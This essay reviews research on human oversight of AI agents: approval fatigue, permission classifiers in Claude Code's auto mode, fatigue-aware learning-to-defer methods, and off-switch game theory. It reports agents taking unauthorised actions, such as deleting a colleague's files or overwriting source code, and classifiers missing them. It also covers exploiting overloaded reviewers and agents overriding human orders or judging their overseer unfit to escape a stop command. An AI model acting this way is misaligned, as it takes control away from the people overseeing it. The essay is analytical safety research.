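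A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, received about 11 prompts each, and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. This rate is harder to compare with those of the other groups, because participants' own rules determined which actions they saw. They were also prompted about 56 unrequested actions that they had said beforehand they would never want, and they approved 24 of them.

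Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes is a light load, so reducing hundreds of prompts to ten might still help. But Yan's results suggest that people may not give each remaining prompt the attention they save on the others.

### Can the classifier take over?

If people catch so little, an obvious response is to let software check the agent. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for many users of its other apps.

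The 89% comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. An earlier Anthropic account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

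*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, has since tested the classifier on that weak point by giving Claude Code 128 tasks whose aim was clear but whose limits were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of all the agent's changes were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard, and they say their result does not contradict the 17%.

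Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks on a newer version and on two rival agents in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Claude Code's classifier missed 54% of unauthorised actions (13 of 24), OpenAI's Codex missed 93% and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%. Most of these failures happened because the user had never stated the rule that the agent broke, which was true of 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions. For example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying "only mine", and the agent deletes a colleague's.

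The researchers then added a sentence to each request setting out what the agent could touch, and ran the checks again on the same actions. Claude Code's classifier now missed 8% of unauthorised actions, compared with 67% in a repeat without the sentence. It also wrongly blocked 2% of permitted actions instead of 42%. When the agents redid the tasks with the sentence included from the start, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a real user's instructions usually are.

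For Marek, this suggests moving one decision to the start of the shift. At 9 p.m. he could tell the agent to free up space but never to delete a backup, which might protect the hospitals better than forty approvals at 4 a.m. That instruction would not cover everything. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code, and auto mode allowed the command. Marek's deletion is also a high-stakes change to a live system, and Anthropic still advises people to review such changes themselves.

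### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", with damage that goes beyond one long session. An agent produces more plans, reasoning and commands than a person can follow, so the person relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. Someone who mostly approves also does less of the underlying work, so they lose track of the situation and eventually lose the skill to judge it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval and make checking even harder.

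In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The evidence is best for short-term effects. For example, in a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people who had relied on an automated system were slower to decide for themselves after it failed.

Evidence of a lasting loss of skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Polish doctors, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed. They also cite brain recordings that indicated weaker connectivity in people writing essays with an AI model, but these are little evidence of whether those people could later spot an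 agent's mistake. Other support comes from blog posts, an anonymous Reddit post and interviews with developers. None of this work tracked over months whether people who oversee agents came to catch fewer errors, so the training loop remains a hypothesis.

If the argument is right, asking less often has a drawback that wouldn't show up in a count of prompts. Joan might lose her ability to manage the household bills sooner if her agent stopped involving her in them, though none of these studies tested people with dementia.

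For workplaces, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the agent. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Marek's employer could add a fake deletion request to his prompts and send a colleague to relieve him if he approved it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge a worker's performance.

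## How can an agent choose what to ask a tiring person?

If a person will properly examine only some of an agent's requests, the agent should send the ones where that person's judgment helps most. Researchers call the general approach "learning to defer", in which a system learns whether a model or a human should decide each case. Most of these methods assume a human who never tires. Several methods from 2026 account for tiredness and do better in simulations, but the tiredness in those simulations is mostly invented. These methods also suit Marek's job much better than Joan's life, because they only work if the right answer becomes known afterwards.

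### Learning to defer

An older approach, rejection learning, passes a case to a human whenever the model's confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores how good the human is at the same task. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment, so rejection learning sends those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

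Learning to defer therefore compares the probability that the model's best answer is right with the probability that the human's answer will be right, and defers if the human's is at least as high. If a safety classifier has a 70% chance of judging one of Marek's commands correctly and Marek has an 85% chance, the command goes to Marek. The classifier would judge the command itself if its chance were 95%. The system learns these probabilities from past cases that include both the right answer and the human's answer, and training penalizes it whenever the decider it chose was wrong. Developers can add a fixed penalty for each deferral so that the human doesn't receive cases where they would hardly help.

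Madras and colleagues treated the human as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Their system can learn that a doctor is less accurate on one kind of melanoma, but not that she is less accurate at the end of a shift. A system like this would send Marek the same commands at 4 a.m. as at 9 p.m.

### Adding tiredness to the model

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a method called FALCON for a human whose accuracy changes during a session. Accuracy, w, depends on the cumulative workload ρ (rho), which is the number of cases the human has decided so far. It first rises as the person warms up:

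w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ / ρ_peak)²

After the peak, it falls along an S-shaped curve:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

Here w₀ is the starting accuracy, w_peak is the highest accuracy, w_base is the floor, and k is the steepness of the fall. Accuracy peaks at ρ_peak and is halfway down to the floor at ρ_mid, both measured as fractions of the session's length, L.

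A session then runs as follows:

1. The system receives the next case and the current value of ρ, which together make up its state.
2. It assigns the case to the AI model or to the human.
3. If the human decides, ρ goes up by one. If the model decides, ρ stays the same.
4. The system earns a point if the answer is right.

Developers also set lower and upper limits on the human's share of the cases. For example, limits of 55% and 65% leave the model with about 40%. The lower limit prevents the system from dropping the human altogether.

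FALCON learns its policy by trial and error over many simulated sessions, using a method called PPO-Lagrangian. PPO makes small changes to the policy in favour of choices that earned more points than expected. The Lagrangian part adds a penalty that grows for as long as the policy keeps breaking the workload limits. Each session draws a new fatigue curve at random, so the policy doesn't depend on one person's pattern.

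### Saving the human for hard cases

In the paper's first example curve, accuracy starts at 0.9, peaks at 1.0 and has a floor of 0.7. The steepness is 0.1. The peak comes at 0.05L and the midpoint at 0.375L, which are 10 and 75 decisions when L is 200.

| Decisions so far | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 75 | 85% |
| 82 | just under 80% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 150 | 70% |

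Suppose the AI model is right 80% of the time, and the human is more accurate than the model for the first 82 decisions and less accurate after that. Over 200 decisions the human averages 81%, so a method that assumed constant accuracy would rate the human slightly above the model for all of them.

Switching to the model after 82 decisions is already a large improvement, but a planner that looks ahead can do better. Suppose the 200 cases alternate between easy ones, where the model is right 95% of the time, and hard ones, where it is right 65% of the time. The model's average is still 80%. The curve then gives these expected results:

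| Who decides | Human decisions | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 0 | 160 |
| The human decides everything | 200 | 162 |
| The human decides the first 82 cases | 82 | 172 |
| Whoever is more accurate at that moment | 126 | 180 |
| The human decides only the hard cases | 100 | 187 |

A planner that looks ahead gives easy cases to the model early in the session, even though the human would do them slightly better, and saves the human's decisions for hard cases. The human adds at most five percentage points of accuracy on an easy case, compared with up to 35 on a hard one, and each easy case tires the human a little more before the next hard one. Choosing whoever is more accurate at that moment ignores this fatigue and sends the human 26 easy cases while they are fresh.

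Like the paper, the example assumes that a person is equally accurate on easy and hard cases and tires equally from both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard cases probably tire people more. If so, hard cases would reduce the person's accuracy faster than the table suggests.

### How well FALCON did

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. They scored each method by its average accuracy over every division of work, from all-human to all-AI. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best earlier method scored 71.0. Its lead was smaller on slides of colon tissue (84.1 against 83.2), microscope images of mouse bone (86.1 against 84.6) and photographs sorted by emotion (64.4 against 63.3).

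FALCON's lead depended heavily on how fast the simulated human tired. When the team trained every method on the fatigue pattern used to test it, FALCON led by 0.8 points with a human who hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. In the main CIFAR-100 test, the simulated humans' accuracy could fall to between 40% and 50%, and real declines may be much gentler. The team also tested a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, who found 78% of cancers at first and 66% after 100 continuous readings. FALCON still beat its rivals on that curve, although the individual answers were simulated.

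A more serious problem is that ρ counts decisions rather than hours awake, although lost sleep is the better-established cause of mistakes. If Marek's agent began a new session at 4 a.m., it would treat him as fresh. The results for the Swedish nurses are consistent with the curve above, because it predicts accuracy above 99% after 26 decisions, but they don't support it.

If Marek's accuracy falls because of the hour, giving easy commands to the model early in the night won't make him more accurate later. The agent should instead bring the hard decisions forward to the evening, or find someone who has slept.

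### When asking more catches less

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the same idea to approval prompts. In its simulation, a guard scores each of a coding agent's proposed actions for risk from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold, and escalates the rest to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%.

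With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest setting escalated 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when everything was escalated. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting escalated 72% of actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% for full escalation. Escalating too little means the guard allows dangerous actions itself, while escalating too much uses up the reviews in which the human is still reliable on harmless actions.

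These numbers are not targets for a real system. Turan assumed the fatigue formula instead of fitting it to data from people, and the formula largely determines the result. If dangerous actions are spread evenly over 125 reviews, the formula alone implies that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 misses about 52% of them. The set contains only 125 actions, which Turan chose to be hard and labelled alone. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas the real testers hired by Anthropic caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Turan acknowledges most of these limits and claims only that danger first falls and then rises as the guard escalates more. Someone could also exploit an overloaded reviewer to get a harmful action through.

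### Asking when the human is busy

Some questions don't need a human because the agent can find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period, it can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the fact, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep searching, then withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

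Suppose Joan's agent is booking a hospital appointment and needs to know whether she wants a lift there. In one of the paper's numerical examples, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, and after two to 14%, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

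The agent should search longer before asking when the penalty for interrupting is higher. In the same example, where each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. A developer could set this penalty higher for Joan on a bad day, so that her agent would search longer before disturbing her. But the penalty would represent only the burden on her. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, so their model covers a busy human but not one whose judgment is impaired.

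Even so, the model is a reason not to judge an agent by how rarely it asks. An agent with other work to do may do best to ask immediately, because it can work while it waits. In one example, the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of such work. Letting agents withdraw questions can also lead them to ask more while lowering the total cost.

The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting. In another example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent probably won't. If these are the only two tasks, the human should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the human can resolve, the human should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find its answer and leave the human free for the third task.

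The exact solution quickly becomes too large to compute, so Wang and colleagues estimate how much each pair of tasks delays the other and add up the results. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's cost averaged 0.07% above the best possible. It was 18% to 31% below the cost of three simple rules, such as always asking. The team also tested the method with language-model agents choosing suppliers and a scripted human available a quarter of the time. When searching was expensive, it cost on average 11.2% less than a version that ignored competition between tasks, but this figure comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely.

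### Following a reviewer's record

FALCON assumes a general shape for fatigue, whereas the system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) learns the pattern from the person's answers. Its network receives each new case along with a record of whether the person's last checked answer was right. It can therefore follow someone whose accuracy drops, recovers after lunch or improves with practice.

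The researchers used data from 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs in order. They chose three workers whose accuracy had changed a lot and simulated experts with the same patterns. With these simulated experts, their method was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. When they replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

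Most of the gain came from knowing in advance when each person would tire. Withholding all feedback about right and wrong answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered somewhat more when the simulated person departed from their usual pattern. The need for advance knowledge is a limitation for an agent with a new overseer, since it has no earlier sessions to learn from.

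Large declines appear to be unusual. In the same data, only 18 of the 2,571 workers (0.7%) became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session. Mou and colleagues also tested their method on chest X-rays, using a fatigue pattern from a study of radiologists over a working week. The measured changes were too small to alter who should decide, so they exaggerated them. With the exaggerated pattern, their method raised a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.836.

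Because whoever is more accurate should decide, tracking a person's fatigue changes who decides only when the person's accuracy crosses the model's. If the person's accuracy falls from 99% to 95% and the model is right 80% of the time, the person should still decide.

The agent learns how the human is doing only from the cases it sends them, so if Marek has a bad hour and the agent stops asking him, it won't find out that a nap has helped. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to check whether the person has recovered. They share Mitchell and colleagues' worry about surveillance of workers, and warn that taking decisions away from a human reduces oversight if the model is making the mistakes. They recommend that experts always be able to override the system.

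### Too little data from real reviewers

None of these methods uses a fatigue curve measured on people who approve an agent's actions. Turan calls for a study to measure one, and believes it would be the first. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from real reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers' approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for an agent called Devin. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, the rise was similar for each agent, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. The code may also have improved, though, so the higher approval rate doesn't establish that reviewers became less accurate.

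A researcher can measure accuracy on photographs because they come labelled with the right answers, but Marek's commands have no such labels. Nearly all of them are harmless, so he could approve 39 in a row without reading them and still have a perfect record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded oversight can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. An agent would learn more about whether Marek is reading the commands from his response to one planted deletion than from those 39 approvals.

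People sometimes disagree about the right answer. Turan had a language model rate 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer rated 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. A system trained on the cautious reviewer's labels would count many of the pragmatic reviewer's approvals as mistakes, and might conclude that an overseer who was relaxed about risk was tired.

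This problem is most serious for Joan's decisions. If her agent learned from what similar customers chose, it would treat her loyalty to her expensive internet provider as an error and gradually stop asking her. These methods can estimate who is more likely to match a known answer, but that estimate only partly settles when an agent should defer.

### Waiting, or asking someone else

FALCON must assign each case immediately, either to the model or to this human. It can't wait for the human to recover, because it assumes that the human's accuracy resets only between sessions. The mathematics doesn't require this assumption. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) models a person whose response to an action weakens with repetition and later recovers. None of the work described here combines that kind of recovery with FALCON's planning.

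Waiting also creates queues. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) includes this delay in a model of human moderators who review social media posts. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, treats escalations as arrivals in a queue. Suppose an agent sends Marek ten decisions an hour at random times, and each takes him five minutes on average. Although he can handle twelve an hour, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 25 minutes before he starts on a decision. Halving the number of decisions cuts the wait to under four minutes. Keeping all ten but adding a second engineer cuts it to about one minute.

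*SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can answer before the action becomes irreversible. That default would protect Marek's backup, but it would not protect the hospitals' access to their records if the disk fills up before anyone answers.

Some existing methods choose which of several people to ask. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) distributed suspected fraud cases among a model and nine simulated analysts, each with a limit on how many they could take. Without such limits, a system would send everything to the best analyst. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It needs only one analyst's answer for each training case, while many earlier methods need every analyst's. But it assumes that each analyst's accuracy stays the same up to the limit.

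*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows people to come and go and their reliability to change. The system learns only whether the decider it chose was right. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the paper proves that the system's average shortfall against the best fixed policy of the same kind shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. But to learn who is reliable, the system sometimes has to choose at random, which could send the decision about the hospitals' only backup to the engineer who has been awake longest.

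## When does an unreliable human give an agent less reason to defer?

The less reliable a human's judgment is, the less an agent gains by asking for it. But if a mistake would be rare but disastrous, an agent that can't trust the answer should not act, rather than go ahead alone. Methods for learning to defer compare a human and a model over many past cases. Game theorists have studied whether to defer on a single action, when the agent has only its own estimates of what the action is worth and how good the human's answer will be.

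### The off-switch game

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. An agent wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows whether U is positive or negative, and the agent doesn't. The agent can do one of three things:

1. act without asking, which yields U;
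2. switch itself off, which yields 0;
3. tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The agent's incentive to ask, Δ, is the average result of asking minus the result of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is an average over the values that the agent thinks U might have. The agent should ask when Δ is positive.

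A perfectly rational human allows every action that would help and stops every action that would harm. Asking is therefore never worse than the alternatives, even if the agent is 99% sure the action is good. The agent loses nothing if the human allows the action and avoids a mistake if the human refuses. Δ is above zero whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm.

The result holds only if the agent is uncertain and the human is competent. If the agent is certain of U, asking can't improve its choice, and any chance of human error makes asking worse. If the human's answers are unrelated to U, as when someone with delirium taps whichever button is nearer, asking is equivalent to choosing at random between acting and stopping, which on average can't do better than taking the option the agent expects to be better.

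Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the same conclusion for an agent that learns a fallible human's preferences from past choices. In 1,000 simulations, the agent never deferred when it kept a single best estimate of those preferences with no measure of its uncertainty.

### The toddler in the car

To allow for mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action with probability

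π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 they are perfectly rational, and as β grows their answers approach a coin toss. At β = 1 they wrongly allow an action worth −2 about 12% of the time, but almost never allow one worth −100.

The paper's example of a human who should not get an off switch is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about its task, which is to drive there safely. The toddler could hardly recognise a fault in the driving, let alone respond sensibly to one. The argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's limited ability to reason.

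If the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the trade-off has an exact form:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

The term π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The benefit of asking therefore grows with the agent's uncertainty, σ², and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad. The expected loss from asking grows with the value the agent expects from the action and with how often the human overrules it. In the car, σ² is small and the toddler's button-pressing hardly depends on the driving, so the expected loss is larger than the benefit.

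The noisy human is a poor model of Marek because they err mostly when little is at stake, which requires always noticing the stakes. Marek errs through inattention, so he may approve deleting the only backup as readily as deleting a temporary file. Anthropic's testers similarly let through clearly dangerous commands.

### Three commands at 4 a.m.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, described a human who makes the right choice with a fixed probability, here called q, regardless of the stakes. This model fits inattention better, and its arithmetic is simple.

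Suppose Marek's agent is considering a command that is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting alone is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average. If the agent asks, it gains 1 when the command is good and Marek rightly approves it, and loses 2 when the command is bad and he wrongly approves it. The average is

0.7q − 0.6(1 − q) = 1.3q − 0.6

This reaches 0.1 when q is about 0.54. Marek needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss to be worth asking, because the agent is so uncertain itself. The table compares this command with two others.

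| Command | Acting alone | Asking | Asking pays from | Below that, the agent should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful: +1 (70%) or −2 (30%) | 0.10 | 1.3q − 0.6 | q ≈ 0.54 | act alone |
| Routine: +1 (95%) or −2 (5%) | 0.85 | 1.05q − 0.1 | q ≈ 0.90 | act alone |
| Dangerous: +1 (95%) or −100 (5%) | −4.05 | 5.95q − 5 | q ≈ 0.84 | do nothing |

Suppose tiredness has lowered Marek's q to 0.8. Asking him about the routine command is worth 0.74, less than the 0.85 from acting alone, mainly because he would block so many harmless commands. Asking him about the dangerous command is worth −0.24, so the agent shouldn't rely on his answer there either, but acting alone would be far worse, at −4.05. His tiredness gives the agent less reason to trust his approval, but it doesn't make the agent's own judgment any safer.

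These thresholds follow from a general rule. Let G be the expected gain (the chance that the action is good times what it would gain) and L the expected loss. Asking is worthwhile when q is at least max(G, L)/(G + L). If G and L are equal, any q above one half is enough. The more unequal they are, the more reliable the human has to be, so an impaired human is most useful when G and L are close.

All of this assumes that doing nothing has a value of 0. If the disk will be full by five, doing nothing has a negative value, and the agent would have to account for that or find a rested engineer.

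### A human who approves nearly everything

If a single accuracy q applies to all commands, the human is as likely to block a good command as to allow a bad one. Real reviewers mostly err by allowing bad commands. Wängberg and colleagues cover this case by letting accuracy differ between good and bad commands. Suppose Marek approves every good command and catches a bad one with probability c. Asking him is then worth G − (1 − c)L, while acting alone is worth G − L.

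Ignoring the interruption, asking is therefore better than acting alone by cL, which is never negative. If Marek approves everything, c is zero and asking adds nothing. If he catches 13.6% of bad commands, as Anthropic's testers did, asking about the routine command adds 0.0136 to its value. Almost any interruption would outweigh that gain.

Asking Marek about the dangerous command is worth −3.37 on average, which is better than acting alone but much worse than doing nothing. He would have to catch 81% of bad commands before asking him was the best choice. So if the agent would not run a command on its own judgment, a habitual approver's "yes" is not a good enough reason to run it.

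Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking carries any penalty, an agent that is certain of the human's preferences never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise an agent for communicating with them. This is a reason not to set a high penalty for disturbing Joan on a bad day, because the penalty also gives her agent a reason to decide without her.

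### When the agent's estimates are wrong

The thresholds are only as reliable as the agent's probability estimates. Suppose the agent mistakes a command with a 70% chance of being good for the routine one. It correctly estimates that Marek is right 80% of the time, which is below the routine command's threshold of 0.90, so it acts without asking him. This yields 0.10 on average, whereas asking would have yielded 0.44. The agent stopped asking because it was overconfident about the command, although its records would show that Marek was tired. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be of little use.

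The agent may also be wrong about q, since signs of impairment are easy to misread. If it estimates Marek's accuracy at 0.95 when it is 0.75, it expects asking about the dangerous command to be worth 0.65, but the true value is −0.54. If it instead underrates him on the routine command, estimating 0.85 when his accuracy is 0.95, it loses only about 0.05 each time it acts alone. But that loss recurs on every such command, and Marek gets no chance to object.

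*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates an agent that doesn't fully know what a human wants. The human gives orders, some of them mistaken, and the agent infers from them how much the human cares about each of several features of an action. It then takes the action that scores best on those estimates, even if the human ordered a different one. If the agent has the right list of features, it eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it corrects the human's mistakes. If the list is missing features, the agent obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the list has irrelevant extra features, the agent is more obedient and still learns to do well.

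If Joan's agent considered only price and speed, no weighting of the two could explain her order to stay with her provider when a rival offers the same speed for less. This kind of agent never follows an order that none of its possible weightings can explain, so it would override her. If it also considered the helpline she likes, her order would make sense.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features in which the agent first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation. For each order, the agent checks whether it would have done the same thing if it had acted on the preferences that best fit that order alone. If the answer is often no, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. They also found that an agent relying only on the best-fitting preferences behaves the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. An agent that also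 uses prior beliefs about what people want lacks this protection. Both results assume the noisily rational human, so they may not hold for someone whose errors follow another pattern.

They ultimately want agents to decide intelligently when to obey, and they agree that a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Until agents can do this, they recommend erring on the side of obedience. This advice protects Joan better than the hospitals' patients, because the danger for her is that the agent overrides a real preference, and the danger for the patients is that it obeys an approval given by someone sleepy.

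The game also gives no value to Joan making the choice herself. Wängberg and colleagues note that an agent whose whole purpose is to benefit a human may still refuse to let that human decide what is good for them. One could add a bonus of, say, 0.2 for each decision Joan makes herself. Asking her about a routine choice would then be worthwhile once q reaches about 0.71, instead of 0.90. But nobody has a way to measure that bonus, and people who regard the decision as her right would object to weighing that right against errors at all.

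### When the human and the agent know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an agent may do best not to ask the human, even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether its code is written for version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that suits the version has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running new code on version 1.0 crashes it, for a payoff of -5, while old code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for a payoff of -1.

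If the agent always asks but can't say which code it has, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about new code. If the agent could tell the human which code it had, the human could make every decision correctly, and the average would be 2.

A good explanation can therefore restore the agent's reason to ask, if the human can take it in. Joan may take in only part of it. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can defer less with a limited message than with none, although their model assumes the human is always rational. Shortening an explanation for Joan may help her answer, but it can also change which questions are worth asking her.

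When several agents share a human overseer, the human's unreliability can lead an agent to defer more rather than less. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can each ask the same fallible human for guidance. When the agents were unsure whether their best actions depended on each other, under some conditions one of them asked for supervision more often as the human became less rational.

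### Vigilance

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what has to be true for an off switch to protect the human. They give three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever it is needed, meaning whenever the information they have implies that letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it.
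- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

They call an agent that meets all three "shutdown instructable" and prove that such an agent does the human no harm on average. The guarantee fails without vigilance, and Marek is not vigilant at 4 a.m. The definition of vigilance does allow false alarms, however, so a human who requests shutdown at every prompt still counts as vigilant.

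Carey and Everitt make the human's vigilance partly the agent's responsibility. An agent is shutdown instructable only in relation to a particular human, and it has to ensure that this human is vigilant. Marek's agent could therefore be shutdown instructable at 9 p.m. but not at 4 a.m., with no change to its software. Carey and Everitt suggest that agents could explain the consequences of their plans, or that AI advisers could debate those plans, but they acknowledge that ensuring vigilance with certainty is a strict requirement.

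The caution condition closes a loophole in which an agent makes itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it, because stopping it would do serious damage. Joan's agent might end up in this position without anyone intending it if, after two years, nobody else knew how her bills got paid.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) removes the human's reliability from the agent's decision. The agent has separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, weighted so that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. Waiting for the human scores +1 on deference, while acting alone and switching itself off each score −1. The agent therefore waits for the human at any value of q, and it gains nothing by underrating Marek.

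But this agent would also wait for the toddler's answer. If Marek's answers were no better than a coin toss, asking him about the dangerous command would be worth about −2 on average. Doing nothing would be better, but the agent scores as badly on deference for switching itself off as for acting alone. The score for avoiding irreversible effects might discourage it from proposing a deletion. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction without benefiting the human, and vice versa. To prove that his design benefits the human, he has to assume vigilance and caution. The agent would ask Marek however unreliable he was, but his reliability would still affect what happens to the backup.

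### Should a stop command require less competence than an approval?

A stop command is an instruction to halt or not to act, while an authorisation is permission to act. There is a good case for an agent accepting a stop command from someone whose authorisation it would not rely on.

One reason is that wrongly approving the dangerous command loses 100, while wrongly stopping it only forgoes a gain of 1. The vigilance condition has the same asymmetry, because an overseer who stops the agent too often wastes its work but keeps the guarantee, while one who approves too often loses the guarantee. The agent can accept "stop" from Marek without knowing whether he is alert, but it needs to know before relying on "go ahead".

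Refusals can also carry more information than approvals. Suppose 5% of commands are bad, and Marek refuses 13.6% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. His approval lowers the chance that a command is bad only from 5% to 4.4%, while his refusal raises it to 26%. This argument doesn't apply to someone who answers at random, because their refusal would leave the chance at 5%.

An agent that relied on this calculation alone would still override some refusals. If a bad command loses only 2, a command with a 26% chance of being bad is worth about +0.2 on average, so the agent would run it even after Marek said no. The case for always obeying a stop command is that people need that command most when the agent is mistaken, and a mistaken agent may also be wrong about its overseer. If the agent could ignore anyone it judged to be impaired, the off switch would fail whenever that judgment was wrong.

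The agent might also have a motive to judge its overseer unfit. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an agent treats its goal as settled, a human's power to override it is a constant disadvantage to the agent, whatever the goal. Such an agent would benefit from finding its overseer unfit, unless it had to obey stop commands either way. In decisions about a person's own life, that person's objection can also carry legal weight even when they lack capacity.

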